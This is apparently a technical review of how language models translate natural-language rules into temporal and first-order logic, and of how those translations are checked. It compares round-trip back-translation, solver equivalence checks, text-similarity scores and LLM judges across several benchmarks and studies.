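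The system also uses Spot to reject contradictions and formulas that are always true. 86.2% of outputs pass the syntax check and these two tests. If these include all the equivalent formulas, about two thirds of the outputs that pass are still wrong. Quansah and Bonnah report that the three tests catch 28.4% of the errors, but their pass rate implies about 19%, since the tests reject 13.8% of outputs and 72.2% of all outputs are wrong.

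They examined 100 of the wrong formulas that passed.

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| An operator applies to the wrong part of the sentence | 41% |
| Confusion between U, W and R | 28% |
| A wrong, missing or invented proposition | 17% |
| Words matched to the wrong meaning in the field | 9% |
| Other | 5% |

An example of the most common error is writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). The two near misses for the consent rule, where U or R replaced W, are examples of the second most common error. Both near misses are well-formed, satisfiable and not always true, so they would pass all three tests.

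General-purpose models did worse on VERIFY. Given five examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced equivalent formulas 15.4% of the time, GPT-4o 14.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12.9%. These models are now well out of date. Danso and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 56 security requirements, also from VERIFY. Without examples, it translated 17 correctly (30%), counting every formula that NuSMV could not compare as wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 9.2% without examples in Quansah and Bonnah's test. Not all of the difference comes from the newer model, because Danso and colleagues had tidied the wording of their sentences.

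*LTLGuard* tests four small models on 70 requirements and measures the effects of enforcing correct syntax and providing relevant examples separately. With constrained decoding to enforce the grammar, the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral Nemo went from 17.1% valid formulas to 85.7%, but only 27.1% were correct. Retrieving similar requirements with their formulas and adding them to the prompt then raised validity by only 7 points but correctness by 40, to 67.1%. Putting the grammar in the prompt without enforcing it made all four models worse in both syntax and meaning.

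### Why do the scores differ so much?

The best equivalence rates in the table below range from about 28% to 86%.

| Test set | Size | Best system | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | About 21,900 sentences | NeuroNL2LTL | 27.8% |
| Robot tasks | Not reported | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.4% |
| Little Tricky Logic and textbooks | 447 sentences | Claude Sonnet | 65% of comparable formulas |
| Random formulas | 5,900 sentences | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0% |
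| VLTL-Bench, rerun by Bayat and colleagues | 42 formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.2% |
| Common requirements | 70 sentences | Qwen2.5-14B in *LTLGuard* | 78.6% |
| nl2spec "hard" set | 36 sentences | Codex in nl2spec, with corrections by users | 86.1% |

The top score, which *LTLGuard* cites, comes from nl2spec, an interactive tool that let users correct translations by Codex, an older OpenAI model. Without those corrections, Codex reached at most 58.3%. The table can't be used to rank the models because both the systems and the test sentences differ. It does suggest that a single accuracy figure for translation into LTL would mean little.

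#### More complex formulas are harder

Bayat and colleagues compiled the set of random formulas to measure the effect of complexity. They used Spot to generate formulas with up to 80 operators and propositions, then removed duplicates, contradictions and formulas that are always true. They used fixed rules to translate the remaining 897 formulas, and alternative forms of many of them, into stiff English, and three language models paraphrased the results.

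The models they tested are the most recent in any of these LTL studies, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.7%, GPT-5.5 62.8%, GPT-5.4 59.0%, Mistral Medium 51.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 44.5%. Giving the models six examples raised their scores by 0.4 to 4 points.

They then used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each kind of complexity with the others held constant. The size of the smallest automaton they could find for the formula mattered most. An increase of one standard deviation in that size cut the odds of a correct translation by about 56%. The same increase in the length of the shortest equivalent formula in the set cut the odds by about 35%, and in the nesting of temporal operators by about 23%. The length of the English sentence had a statistically significant effect for only one of the five models.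 A long rule with a simple structure may therefore be easier to translate than a short one with nested conditions. People rarely write rules as complex as the largest random formulas, so the average scores may understate how well the models translate ordinary rules.

Bayat and colleagues designed their set partly in response to VLTL-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that produces many sentences from only 43 formula patterns. They cite reported accuracies of around 95% to 100% on it, but in their own runs the five models scored 61.9% to 76.2%. Bayat and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their scores are all multiples of 1/42, so they seem to have counted each of the 42 distinct formulas once, while the original results may give more weight to patterns that occur often.

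Scores also fall when the model has to connect everyday language to the propositions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.4% on the robot tasks, where sentences describe reaching coloured regions, compared with 67.7% on random formulas that name the propositions directly.

#### The English can be wrong

Bayat and colleagues checked by hand each paraphrase that all five models failed to translate. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by 9.3 percentage points without examples and 10.7 points with them. Many apparent translation errors were therefore caused by errors in the English paraphrases.

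The reported scores may be slightly too high, because this way of checking corrects bad sentences on which every model failed but leaves those on which at least one model happened to produce the expected formula.

#### The reference may be only one reading

*LTLGuard* gives the sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" as an example of the problem. The condition in the reference formula is that a and b are not both true, while in the system's formula it is that both are false, which is an equally natural reading. An equivalence check marks the system's formula as an error.

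The sentence belongs to nl2spec's set of 36 difficult requirements. With Qwen2.5-14B, *LTLGuard* matched the reference for 50.0% of them. When its developers also accepted other plausible readings, the score rose to 63.9%, so 5 of the 18 mismatches were arguably not errors. The higher figure depends on the developers' judgement of what is plausible. One of the 36 sentences was also too garbled to understand.

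The retrieved examples can determine which reading the system chooses. Fifteen of the 36 requirements had the same structure as one of the stored examples. With those examples available, the strict score rose from 50.0% to 75.0%. Changing the formula stored with an example changed the system's translation to match. This helps a team apply one convention consistently, but it also means part of the 75% reflects access to the benchmark's conventions.

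### Comparing formulas as text

Some evaluations compare the formulas as strings instead of using a solver. Exact match is the strictest comparison, while BLEU gives partial credit for shared sequences of symbols. Both can be badly wrong about whether two formulas mean the same thing, as two variants of the consent formula show. The BLEU scores below treat each symbol, including each bracket, as a word.

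| Compared with G(w → (¬s W c)) | Equivalent? | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(w → (¬s U c)) | No | No | 0.70 |
| ¬F(w ∧ (¬c U (s ∧ ¬c))) | Yes | No | 0 |

The wrong formula differs from the original in one symbol out of 11. The equivalent formula shares no four-symbol sequence with the original, so its standard BLEU score is zero.

In Danso and colleagues' main test, the model's formula exactly matched the reference's structure in 18.7% of cases and was equivalent to the reference in 24.37%. Even if every exact match is also equivalent, at least 23% of the equivalent formulas have a different structure from the reference. These averages probably have the same counting problem as before, but the gap is in the expected direction.

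Aruta and colleagues found a much larger gap between exact match and acceptance by a language-model judge. For GPT-5.4 without examples, 21.3% of formulas matched the reference exactly, and the judge accepted 69.4% in total. No solver checked the extra formulas the judge accepted, so the 69.4% figure does not measure formal equivalence.

### The case for using judges instead

Aruta and colleagues chose not to use a formal check. They work with ATL and its extension ATL\*, which add statements about what a group of agents can achieve. For example, ⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩F at_base means the drone has a strategy that guarantees at_base will eventually be true, whatever the other agents do.

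They call formal equivalence "ill-posed" for their task because the names of agents and propositions come from each English request, so the translation and the reference formula have no shared model in which to evaluate them. They add that a faithful translation may use different names from the reference, and that checking equivalence in ATL\* takes a lot of computation.

An LTL equivalence check covers all traces without needing a particular system, and equivalence in ATL can similarly cover all possible games between the agents, so the objection about the missing model is not convincing. The objection about names is stronger, but it applies to any benchmark that lets models choose propositions freely. A fixed mapping would remove this objection, though the benchmark would then no longer test how models choose propositions.

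Aruta and colleagues used six language models as judges to compare formulas that use different names, and checked the models' judgements against those of human experts. Two experts independently labelled 599 translations and agreed on 99.5% of them. After discussion they still disagreed on one, which left 598 for the comparison. The table includes Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

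| Judge | Agreement with experts | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

The sample deliberately includes many cases on which the judges disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on typical translations. Even so, GPT-5.4 was the best translator in the study but did poorly as a judge. It accepted 63.4% of its own translations made with examples, while Llama accepted 85.6% of them.

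The judges disagreed mainly over names. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 often rejected a formula because it used `patient_discharged` where the reference had `discharged`, despite instructions to accept such differences. Both rejected 1,167 translations that Llama accepted. Experts had labelled 186 of these, and their labels agreed with Llama in 160 cases and with the GPT models in 26. Llama was wrong in about 14% of the labelled cases, which matters if the judge is used to keep faulty formulas from reaching a monitor.

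Matching names is a separate task from comparing logic, and only the matching needs a judge. A person or a language model could decide that patient_discharged means the same as discharged, and a solver could then compare the formulas. Danso and colleagues did this by aligning propositions by hand and then running NuSMV.

Aruta and colleagues also handle ambiguity in a useful way. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" could mean that each rover can do this alone or that the rovers can do it together. The benchmark stores a formula for each reading and requires the model to produce both. A formal check could do the same if the names matched, and it would then not penalize a translator for choosing the reading that the reference left out.

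### When the reference is itself a translation

In a round trip, f takes the place of the benchmark's reference formula. The reference has usually had some human review or has a known origin, while f has just been generated by a language model. f and f' can disagree even when f is correct, as in the earlier "until" case.

Bayat and colleagues' benchmark of random formulas gives some idea of how often a round trip might reject a correct formula. The benchmark turns a formula into English and asks a model to turn the English back into a formula, which corresponds to steps 2 and 3. If a round trip succeeded as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did in that test, it would reject about a third of correct formulas. The rejection rate should be lower for simple rules, but it could be higher if nobody corrected the English, since the published scores come after the manual rewriting.

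The wording of the back-translation can also affect the result. One version of *LTLGuard* correctly translated "Every request is eventually granted" as G(request → F granted), but translated "No request remains ungranted" as G(request → F G granted), which requires "granted" to eventually become true and stay true forever after a request. If step 2 produced the second wording, a correct f would fail the check.

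Fixed conversion rules can eliminate these false alarms. Quansah and Bonnah wrote rules to convert LTL into their restricted English and a parser to convert it back, and Spot confirmed that all 15 million formulas they tested came back equivalent. But if steps 2 and 3 used such rules, agreement would be meaningless, because every f would pass whether or not it matched the original rule.

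## Which mistakes does formal agreement after a round trip reveal, and which does it hide?

A formal comparison cannot detect a mistake in step 1 if steps 2 and 3 both preserve meaning. If the back-translation, x', means exactly what the first formula, f, means, and the second formula, f', means exactly what x' means, then f' is equivalent to f. The formulas agree even if f is a terrible translation of the original rule, x. Fixed conversion rules produce this agreement by design, and a language model that did steps 2 and 3 perfectly would produce it too.

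Every disagreement therefore involves a change of meaning in step 2 or step 3. A mistake in step 1 can't cause a disagreement by itself, so the formal comparison reveals it only if a later step also goes wrong. This means the comparison will reveal fewer step 1 mistakes when the model is better at steps 2 and 3.

### Five ways for a round trip to go wrong

The table gives the result of each comparison in five cases. We assume that the comparisons work perfectly, which is realistic for a solver but not for a similarity score or a language-model judge. A false alarm is a comparison that fails even though f is correct.

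| Case | Step 1 (x to f) | Step 2 (f to x') | Step 3 (x' to f') | Text comparison | Formal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | wrong | faithful | faithful | catches the error | misses it |
| Silent correction | wrong | restores the rule's meaning | faithful | misses the error | catches it |
| Faulty description | right | wrong | faithful | false alarm | false alarm |
| Faulty retranslation | right | faithful | wrong | passes, correctly | false alarm |
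| Repeated error | wrong | restores the rule's meaning | repeats the mistake of step 1 | misses the error | misses it |

In the consent rule, one mistake in step 1 can lead to three of these cases. Suppose step 1 misreads "unless" and produces G(w → (¬s U c)), which requires the user to consent again at some point.

- **Inherited error.** Step 2 describes this formula correctly: "After a withdrawal, the agent must not send data until the user consents again, and the user must eventually do so." Step 3 turns the sentence back into the same formula. The formulas agree, and only the last clause of x' gives the mistake away.
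- **Silent correction.** Step 2 writes "After a withdrawal, the agent must not send data unless the user consents again." This misdescribes f but matches the original rule, so the text comparison passes. Step 3 reads "unless" correctly and uses W. The formulas now differ on the trace where the user never returns.
- **Repeated error.** Step 2 writes the same sentence with "unless", but step 3 misreads it just as step 1 did and uses U. Both comparisons pass.

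Karia and colleagues give real examples of the mistakes behind the other two cases. The first is a faulty description. One model had to describe ¬p11 ∧ ¬p8, which means that both propositions are false, but it wrote that they are not both true, which allows one of them to be true. The second is a faulty retranslation. Another model correctly described ¬p3 ∧ ¬p7 as "p3 is not true and p7 is also not true", but the translation back into logic had "or" instead of "and".

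Sometimes neither step is clearly at fault. One description began "It is not the case that proposition p10 is true and either". The negation covered only p10 in the starting formula but everything that followed in the returned one. The English allows both readings, and this ambiguity in x' can make a correct f fail the formal comparison.

The formulas also agree if step 2 makes a mistake and step 3 happens to undo it. But with perfect comparisons, a wrong f can pass both only if all three steps make mistakes and step 3 repeats step 1's error, which undoes step 2's. To pass the text comparison, x' must mean the same as x, so step 2 must have misdescribed f. To pass the formal comparison, f' must be equivalent to f, so step 3 must have mistranslated x' in the same way that step 1 mistranslated x.

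### Mistakes that steps 1 and 3 share

Three matching mistakes would be rare if they were independent, but steps 1 and 3 are the same task, turning English into a formula, and one model usually does both. A single error can even cause all three. A model that treats "unless" and U as equivalent will translate "unless" as U, describe U as "unless", and then translate "unless" as U again.

When step 2 restores the original wording, step 3 receives the same input as step 1. The formal comparison then tests only whether the translator gives the same answer twice. A model that always gives the same output for the same prompt would repeat any mistake it made in step 1.

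Amrollahi and colleagues list shared mistakes among the limitations of their method. In their example, step 1 silently drops a condition and step 3 reproduces the omission from the back-translation. If step 2 describes the shortened formula faithfully, x' already lacks the condition, and step 3 is right to leave it out. A text comparison can catch this inherited error. It would be a repeated error only if step 2 restored the condition and step 3 dropped it again.

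Using a different model for step 3 could prevent some repeated errors. *AIProver* (2026), which concerns the formalization of mathematics, uses a separate model to check English descriptions of formal statements, partly because that model "does not share the writer's blind spots". A different model doesn't help with inherited errors, because if it translates x' accurately, it will return the wrong formula, just as the first model would have. It also can't compensate for a gap in the vocabulary that both steps receive.

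Inherited errors are probably the most common result of a mistake in step 1, because step 2 is the easier direction. *AIProver* describes translation from formal statements into English as far more reliable than the reverse. A formal statement is complete and unambiguous, while a translator working from English has to guess what was left out. *AIProver* reports that the errors in descriptions of formal statements are mostly omissions and drifting paraphrases. If the same is true of rules, step 2 will usually preserve a mistake in f, and the formal comparison will miss it.

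Hiding the rule from the describing model, as Amster and colleagues do, makes the model more likely to report f faithfully. That helps a text comparison, but a formal comparison can catch a mistake in step 1 only if step 2 or step 3 departs from f.

### Agreement on 227 Texas rules

If this argument is right, formal agreement should be poor evidence about step 1. But Amrollahi and colleagues' Texas statute study (April 2026, later revised) found that back-translations matched the original rules more often when the formulas agreed.

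The study covers 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code (e.g. overtaking, signalling and speed limits) and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code (e.g. hunting licences and protected species). Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, each made the full round trip for every rule. Each step was a separate call with no memory of the others. If a formula was malformed, the model had up to five attempts to correct it. The solver Z3 then compared f with f'.

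Amrollahi and colleagues checked the results against the original text by running their natural language inference (NLI) model on x and x'. They count a back-translation as drifted if the model labels the pair "Contradiction" or "Unrelated". The next table shows the results before any repair.

| Rules and model | Formulas agreed | Drift where they agreed | Drift where they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
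| Traffic, Claude | 67 of 150 (44.7%) | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Traffic, GPT | 92 of 150 (61.3%) | 13.0% | 29.3% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 48 of 77 (62.3%) | 25.0% | 34.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 19.6% | 28.0% |
| All | 258 of 453 (57.0%) | 15.1% | 24.1% |

GPT-5.2 has only 76 wildlife rules because it never produced a usable first formula for one of the 77. In an earlier version of the study, Amrollahi and colleagues reported its agreement rate as 66.2%, counting the same 51 agreeing rules out of all 77.

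Drift was more common among disagreeing rules for both models and both sets of rules, but the association was modest. Using disagreement to detect drift would catch 47 of the 86 drifting back-translations (55%) and falsely flag 148 of the 367 others (40%).

#### What drift does and doesn't measure

Drift is an imperfect measure of whether f is right, partly because x', the description written in step 2, affects both comparisons. If f is correct but step 2 describes it badly, the bad description can cause drift and, when step 3 translates it, a disagreement as well. Some of the relation between drift and disagreement may therefore come from faulty descriptions rather than errors in f.

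The measure also excludes many subtle mistakes, because the labels for one-way entailment, "Strengthened" and "Weakened", don't count as drift. An inherited error of the "until" kind would not count even if the NLI model labelled it correctly.

#### The human check

A small human check avoids both problems by comparing x directly with f. One of the study's authors, trained in formal methods, judged 25 formulas from the Claude runs without seeing Z3's verdicts.

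| Verdict on the round trip | Formulas | Faithful | One detail wrong | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Disagreed | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The errors were in details such as a numerical bound, a qualifier or the scope of a condition. One of the 14 agreeing formulas (7%) was not fully faithful, compared with 3 of the 11 disagreeing ones (27%). This is consistent with the drift results, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. If agreement were unrelated to faithfulness, at least three of the four imperfect formulas would still fall in the disagreeing group about one time in five.

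Eight of the 11 formulas that failed the formal comparison were faithful. For these rules, the fault lay in the description or the retranslation, not in f. Discarding all 11 formulas would have removed eight faithful ones to eliminate three with minor faults.

### Why would disagreement predict mistakes in step 1?

Silent corrections are one possible explanation for the link between disagreement and a wrong f. Another is that difficult rules make errors more likely at every step. A rule with nested conditions and an exception is hard to translate into logic, hard to describe afterwards and hard to translate again. Disagreement and mistakes in step 1 would then both be more common for difficult rules, even if neither influenced the other. This is an interpretation that the study does not test.

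An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of the rules are easy and half are hard. For easy rules, step 1 is wrong 2% of the time, and the later steps return an equivalent formula 90% of the time. For hard rules, the figures are 30% and 40%. Within each group, suppose the later steps are equally likely to return an equivalent formula whether step 1 was right or wrong. Someone who already knows whether a rule is easy or hard then learns nothing more from agreement about whether f is correct. Yet overall, 11% of the agreeing formulas are wrong, compared with 26% of the disagreeing ones, because most of the disagreements come from hard rules.

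One way to test the interpretation is to hold difficulty constant. *FOL-Proof* comes close by comparing correct formulas with copies that each contain one deliberate error. On one of its test sets, the formal round-trip check rejected only 22% of the faulty copies.

If this interpretation is right, disagreement mainly indicates that a rule is difficult and worth rechecking. A simpler measure, such as the number of conditions and exceptions in the rule, might then predict mistakes about as well as disagreement does. A mistake in a simple rule would also probably pass the check, because the later steps would easily preserve it.

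### Does repairing disagreements weaken the signal?

Amrollahi and colleagues also use disagreements to guide repairs. When f and f' differ, a language model receives all four items and compares x with f, then f with x', then x' with f'. It reports the first step that changed the meaning and explains what went wrong. Another call rewrites the output of that step, and the later steps run again. The process stops when the formulas agree or after three rounds.

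With Claude in every role, agreement rose to 85.3% for traffic rules and 85.7% for wildlife rules. With GPT-5.2, it rose to 82.7% and 78.9%. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly, attributing them to step 1 in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. After the instruction to check the steps in order was removed from the prompt, those shares were only 9% and 16% in a new set of diagnoses. Having Claude diagnose GPT-5.2's translations raised agreement to 90.7% and 94.7%.

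Diagnosis includes comparing the rule directly with f, which the formal check does not do. But diagnosis happens only after a disagreement, so it misses inherited errors, which don't cause one.

#### How a repair can preserve a mistake

The goal of repair is to make f and f' agree, but they can agree even when f is wrong. In the silent correction from the consent example, f has U, x' has "unless" and f' has W, so the right repair is to change f. If the diagnosing model fails to detect the mistake in f, it will next find that x' omits a requirement of f. Step 2 then rewrites x' to say that the user must eventually consent, and step 3 produces U. The formulas now agree but f is still wrong, so the repair has turned the silent correction into an inherited error that the formal comparison no longer detects.

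Repeated attempts also make agreement more likely. If each round trip independently has a 40% chance of returning an equivalent formula, at least one of four attempts will succeed 87% of the time. A pass after several attempts should therefore count as weaker evidence than a pass on the first, other things being equal.

#### Drift after repair

The following totals combine both models and both sets of rules, with each model diagnosing its own translations.

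| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas agreed | 258 | 378 |
| Drift where they agreed | 39 (15.1%) | 57 (15.1%) |
| Formulas disagreed | 195 | 75 |
| Drift where they disagreed | 47 (24.1%) | 23 (30.7%) |
| Drift in total | 86 of 453 (19.0%) | 80 of 453 (17.7%) |

By this measure, repair did not make agreement less trustworthy. Rules that already agreed kept their original translations, so we can isolate the 120 that repair brought into agreement by subtracting the counts before repair from those after it. Of these 120, 18 drifted (15.0%), almost the same share as among the rules that agreed at first. The gap between agreeing and disagreeing rules widened after repair.

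Repair raised agreement by 26 percentage points but reduced the total share of drifting back-translations by just over one point. Most of the change came from easily resolved disagreements moving into the agreeing group, which left a higher concentration of drift in the remaining group. The number of drifting back-translations that passed the formal check rose from 39 to 57.

The pattern was not uniform. For Claude's traffic rules, drift after repair rose from 7.5% to 9.4% where the formulas agreed and fell from 15.7% to 13.6% where they disagreed, so the gap narrowed and the signal became weaker. Only 22 of these rules still disagreed after repair, and 3 of them drifted, so one more or fewer would noticeably change the result. Drift also can't show whether repair preserved subtle mistakes, because the measure excludes cases where only one formula entails the other. The human check can't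 show this either, because Amrollahi and colleagues do not separate formulas that agreed at once from those that agreed after repair.

The disagreeing group also includes some rules without a clear verdict, because Z3 returned "unknown" or an error for seven rules across the repair experiments.

### Rules that resisted repair

Amrollahi and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones, one that repairs a random step and one that redoes the whole round trip. For 26 of the rules, none of the three methods reached agreement within three rounds. These rules had four recurring kinds of difficulty.

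- **Gaps in the vocabulary.** The list of predicates lacks one that the rule needs, and steps 1 and 3 choose different substitutes.
- **Compound conditions.** The rule has nested conditions or alternatives, and the two formulas arrange "and" and "or" differently.
- **Exceptions.** The rule suspends an obligation under some condition. Step 2 restates the exception as a positive statement, and step 3 turns that into the opposite of the intended meaning.
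- **Thresholds that depend on something else.** A numerical limit varies with another quantity, and the translations often drop the connection.

These patterns support the idea that a difficult rule can cause errors in several steps. They also show how much detecting those errors depends on luck. A missing predicate leads to a disagreement only when the two steps use different substitutes for it. If both use the same one, the rule passes with the predicate still missing.

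A dropped connection can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose a rule sets a lower speed limit for trucks at night. If step 1 leaves out "at night", a faithful description and f' will leave it out too. The two formulas will then agree, although both apply the lower limit all day. The formal comparison reveals the problem only if one formula keeps the connection and the other loses it. The 26 rules are therefore a sample of difficult rules whose difficulties happened to show up in the comparison, and the rules that agreed may contain the same kinds of mistake.

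### Round trips that start from a formula

Formal agreement tests steps 2 and 3, so it is well suited to measuring how reliably a model performs them. Karia and colleagues use it for this purpose in AutoEval, the formula-first benchmark they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. The benchmark has about 85,000 distinct expressions in five sets.

| Set | Approximate size | Most complex expressions |
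|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic in a fixed form (3-CNF) | 10,000 | 59 operators |
| Propositional logic in any form | 20,000 | 40 operators |
| First-order logic with artificial names | 19,000 | 37 operators |
| First-order logic with English verbs and personal names | 19,000 | 37 operators |
| Regular expressions | 20,000 | 40 levels of nesting |

A 3-CNF formula is a series of clauses joined by "and", each containing three propositions or negated propositions joined by "or". A regular expression is a pattern for strings of characters. For example, 10* matches a 1 followed by zero or more 0s.

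Karia and colleagues compare logical formulas using tools such as Z3 and the theorem prover Prover9. To compare two regular expressions, they convert each to its smallest deterministic automaton and test whether the two automata have the same structure. Only 0.66% of comparisons timed out. Another program checks that the English description doesn't just copy parts of the formula, which would make the return translation trivial.

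#### Accuracy falls as formulas grow

The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and several small open models. They adjusted the prompts until at least one model scored 95% or more on the 3-CNF set, so low scores on other sets are less likely to be due to the prompts. On the other logic sets, no model returned an equivalent formula more than half the time for formulas with more than 20 operators. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, also failed to preserve meaning reliably in a smaller test of about 400 expressions.

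GPT-4o returned an equivalent formula in 79% of cases for first-order formulas with up to six operators, and in 32% for a range extending to 30 operators. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 36% and 9%. These models are well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But the decline fits the idea that complexity causes errors in the later steps of a round trip, and Bayat and colleagues found a similar decline with much newer models in LTL.

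Many failures involved negation and brackets. Models got wrong how much of a formula a "not" covered, or omitted the names of propositions, so the description lacked the information needed to rebuild the formula.

#### Language models as equivalence checkers

Karia and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the solver. They gave each model a starting formula and the one GPT-4o had returned, and asked it to explain its reasoning and then answer yes or no on whether the two were equivalent. They compared these answers with the solver's results. The models did well on short expressions, but their F1 scores fell sharply as the expressions grew.

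The models were biased towards judging pairs equivalent. They were nearly perfect on the 3-CNF set, but most of the pairs there were equivalent, so a model that always gave that answer would also have scored well. In two of its mistakes, ChatGPT missed a small difference.

- It judged 100\* and 1(0\*) equivalent. The pattern 100\* requires at least one 0 after the 1, while 1(0\*) also matches a 1 on its own.
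- It judged two first-order formulas equivalent although one had a double negation where the other had a single one. It cited the rule that a double negation cancels out, then concluded that "not not p" is the same as "not p".

A formal tool gets both pairs right and can return a counterexample, such as the string "1" or a suitable situation. Using a language model for this comparison would lose the main advantage of working with formulas, because text comparison tends to miss small differences.

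#### What the score says about a particular rule

AutoEval scores are a useful guide to a model's general ability. They had a correlation of at least 0.7 with scores on most of the other tests of formal translation and reasoning that Karia and colleagues examined. But the test doesn't use any rules, so the score describes the translator, not how faithful any particular formula is.

For someone checking real rules, the score helps predict how many correct formulas a round trip will reject, but not how many wrong ones it will catch. A model that returns 95% of the correct formulas will also return about 95% of the wrong ones, unless mistakes tend to make a formula harder to describe or translate back.

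## What happens when both kinds of comparison are tried on the same translations?

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz run several checks on the same pairs of English sentences and first-order formulas, so the material can't account for differences in the results. They test a direct judge, three text comparisons (TF-IDF, two-way inference and clause coverage), a formal round trip, and a combined check that accepts a formula only if both two-way inference and the formal round trip accept it. The cut-offs of 0.75 for TF-IDF and 0.60 for clause coverage come from VeriTrans and Liu and colleagues' work on Java conditions.

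Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, three small open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, each served in turn as the language model. Each described a formula with a fixed prompt and no randomness, so all the checks that use a given model's back-translation should use the same x'.

ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA are established reasoning benchmarks with short, simple sentences such as "Calm, blue things are warm." Clark and Katz suspected these would be too easy, so they added LongFaithCheck, whose sentences each contain 7 to 10 predicates.

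### One deliberate error per formula

The first test uses correct formulas and copies with one error each. One sentence from the prompts is "If someone is luminous and they admire the otter then they are not placid." Its formula is

∀x((Luminous(x) ∧ Admire(x, Otter)) → ¬Placid(x))

where ∀ means "for all". The table applies each kind of edit to it, with ∃ for "there exists".

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
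| Reverse the arguments | ∀x((Luminous(x) ∧ Admire(Otter, x)) → ¬Placid(x)) |
| Remove (or add) a negation | ∀x((Luminous(x) ∧ Admire(x, Otter)) → Placid(x)) |
| Reverse the implication | ∀x(¬Placid(x) → (Luminous(x) ∧ Admire(x, Otter))) |
| Delete a condition | ∀x(Admire(x, Otter) → ¬Placid(x)) |
| Swap the quantifier | ∃x((Luminous(x) ∧ Admire(x, Otter)) → ¬Placid(x)) |
| Substitute a name | ∀x((Luminous(x) ∧ Admire(x, Crane)) → ¬Placid(x)) |

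An edit can leave the meaning unchanged by accident, so the solver Z3 searched for a situation in which the original and the edited formula have different truth values. Suppose there are only Ann, the otter and the crane. All three are placid, only Ann is luminous, Ann admires only the otter, and the other two admire no one. The original formula is false because of Ann, but five of the six edited formulas are true. The sixth, which has a condition deleted, is also false. If Ann isn't luminous, the original is true but the sixth is still false.

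Editing 4,297 correct formulas from ProofWriter produced 21,584 new ones, and editing 9,494 from PrOntoQA produced 27,255. Z3 confirmed that all of these edited formulas differed in meaning from the originals. LongFaithCheck has 1,000 correct and 1,000 edited formulas. Clark and Katz don't report results by type of edit, so we can't tell whether, say, reversed arguments are harder to catch than a missing negation.

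The next table gives the results with Qwen, the best direct judge of the three models. "Right" is the percentage of correct formulas accepted (accept recall), and "wrong" is the percentage of edited formulas rejected (reject specificity).

| Check | ProofWriter: right | wrong | PrOntoQA: right | wrong | LongFaithCheck: right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 80.1 | 97.8 | 94.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 49.9 |
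| Clause coverage | 53.0 | 86.3 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 59.1 | 68.4 |
| Two-way inference | 39.8 | 81.1 | 69.7 | 77.7 | 37.8 | 71.8 |
| TF-IDF | 27.7 | 82.7 | 40.7 | 87.3 | 33.3 | 76.2 |
| Formal round trip | 90.3 | 22.0 | 93.1 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 96.0 |
| Combined check | 37.1 | 84.6 | 64.1 | 81.9 | 3.7 | 98.5 |

On the short sentences, the formal round trip accepted over 90% of correct formulas but also about 80% of wrong ones. On the long sentences, it rejected almost everything. A majority vote of the three models gave similar results. On ProofWriter, the vote accepted 89.6% of correct formulas and rejected 30.9% of wrong ones. The corresponding figures were 94.2% and 16.0% on PrOntoQA, and 0.9% and 98.8% on LongFaithCheck.

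#### Short sentences: the error survives the trip

A faithful description of the formula with reversed arguments is "If something is luminous and the otter admires it, then it is not placid", and translating that sentence faithfully gives the same wrong formula. This is the inherited error from the five-case analysis, and the results suggest that it is by far the most common outcome for short sentences.

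The descriptions usually contained evidence of the error. On PrOntoQA, clause coverage rejected 97.6% of the wrong formulas by comparing Qwen's descriptions with the original sentences. The formal round trip used the same descriptions but not the original sentences, and rejected 17.3%.

Formal agreement is therefore weak evidence that a short formula is correct. Suppose 10% of the formulas in a collection are wrong. At the ProofWriter rates, 8.8% of those that pass the formal round trip would still be wrong, compared with 0.3% of those that pass the direct judge. A failure is somewhat more informative, since it would raise the chance of an error from 10% to 20%.

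The small remaining signal may come from edits that are hard to put into English. For example, the formula with the swapped quantifier is true if anything isn't luminous, but a model might describe it as "Someone luminous who admires the otter is not placid", which would translate back into a different formula.

#### Long sentences: nothing survives the trip

On LongFaithCheck, Qwen returned an equivalent formula for 4.9% of correct formulas and 4.0% of wrong ones. The check therefore rejected 96% of wrong formulas, but this is not evidence that it works, because rejecting every formula would give a rate of 100%.

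The models usually failed to translate sentences of this length correctly. When they translated the original LongFaithCheck sentences into logic, which is the same task as step 3 of the round trip, 43% of the results were malformed and only 23% were correct.

The direct judges erred in the opposite direction, accepting many wrong formulas. Qwen accepted nearly all the correct long formulas but also half of the wrong ones. Phi rejected only 29.3% of the wrong formulas and Mistral only 5.0%.

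#### The text comparisons

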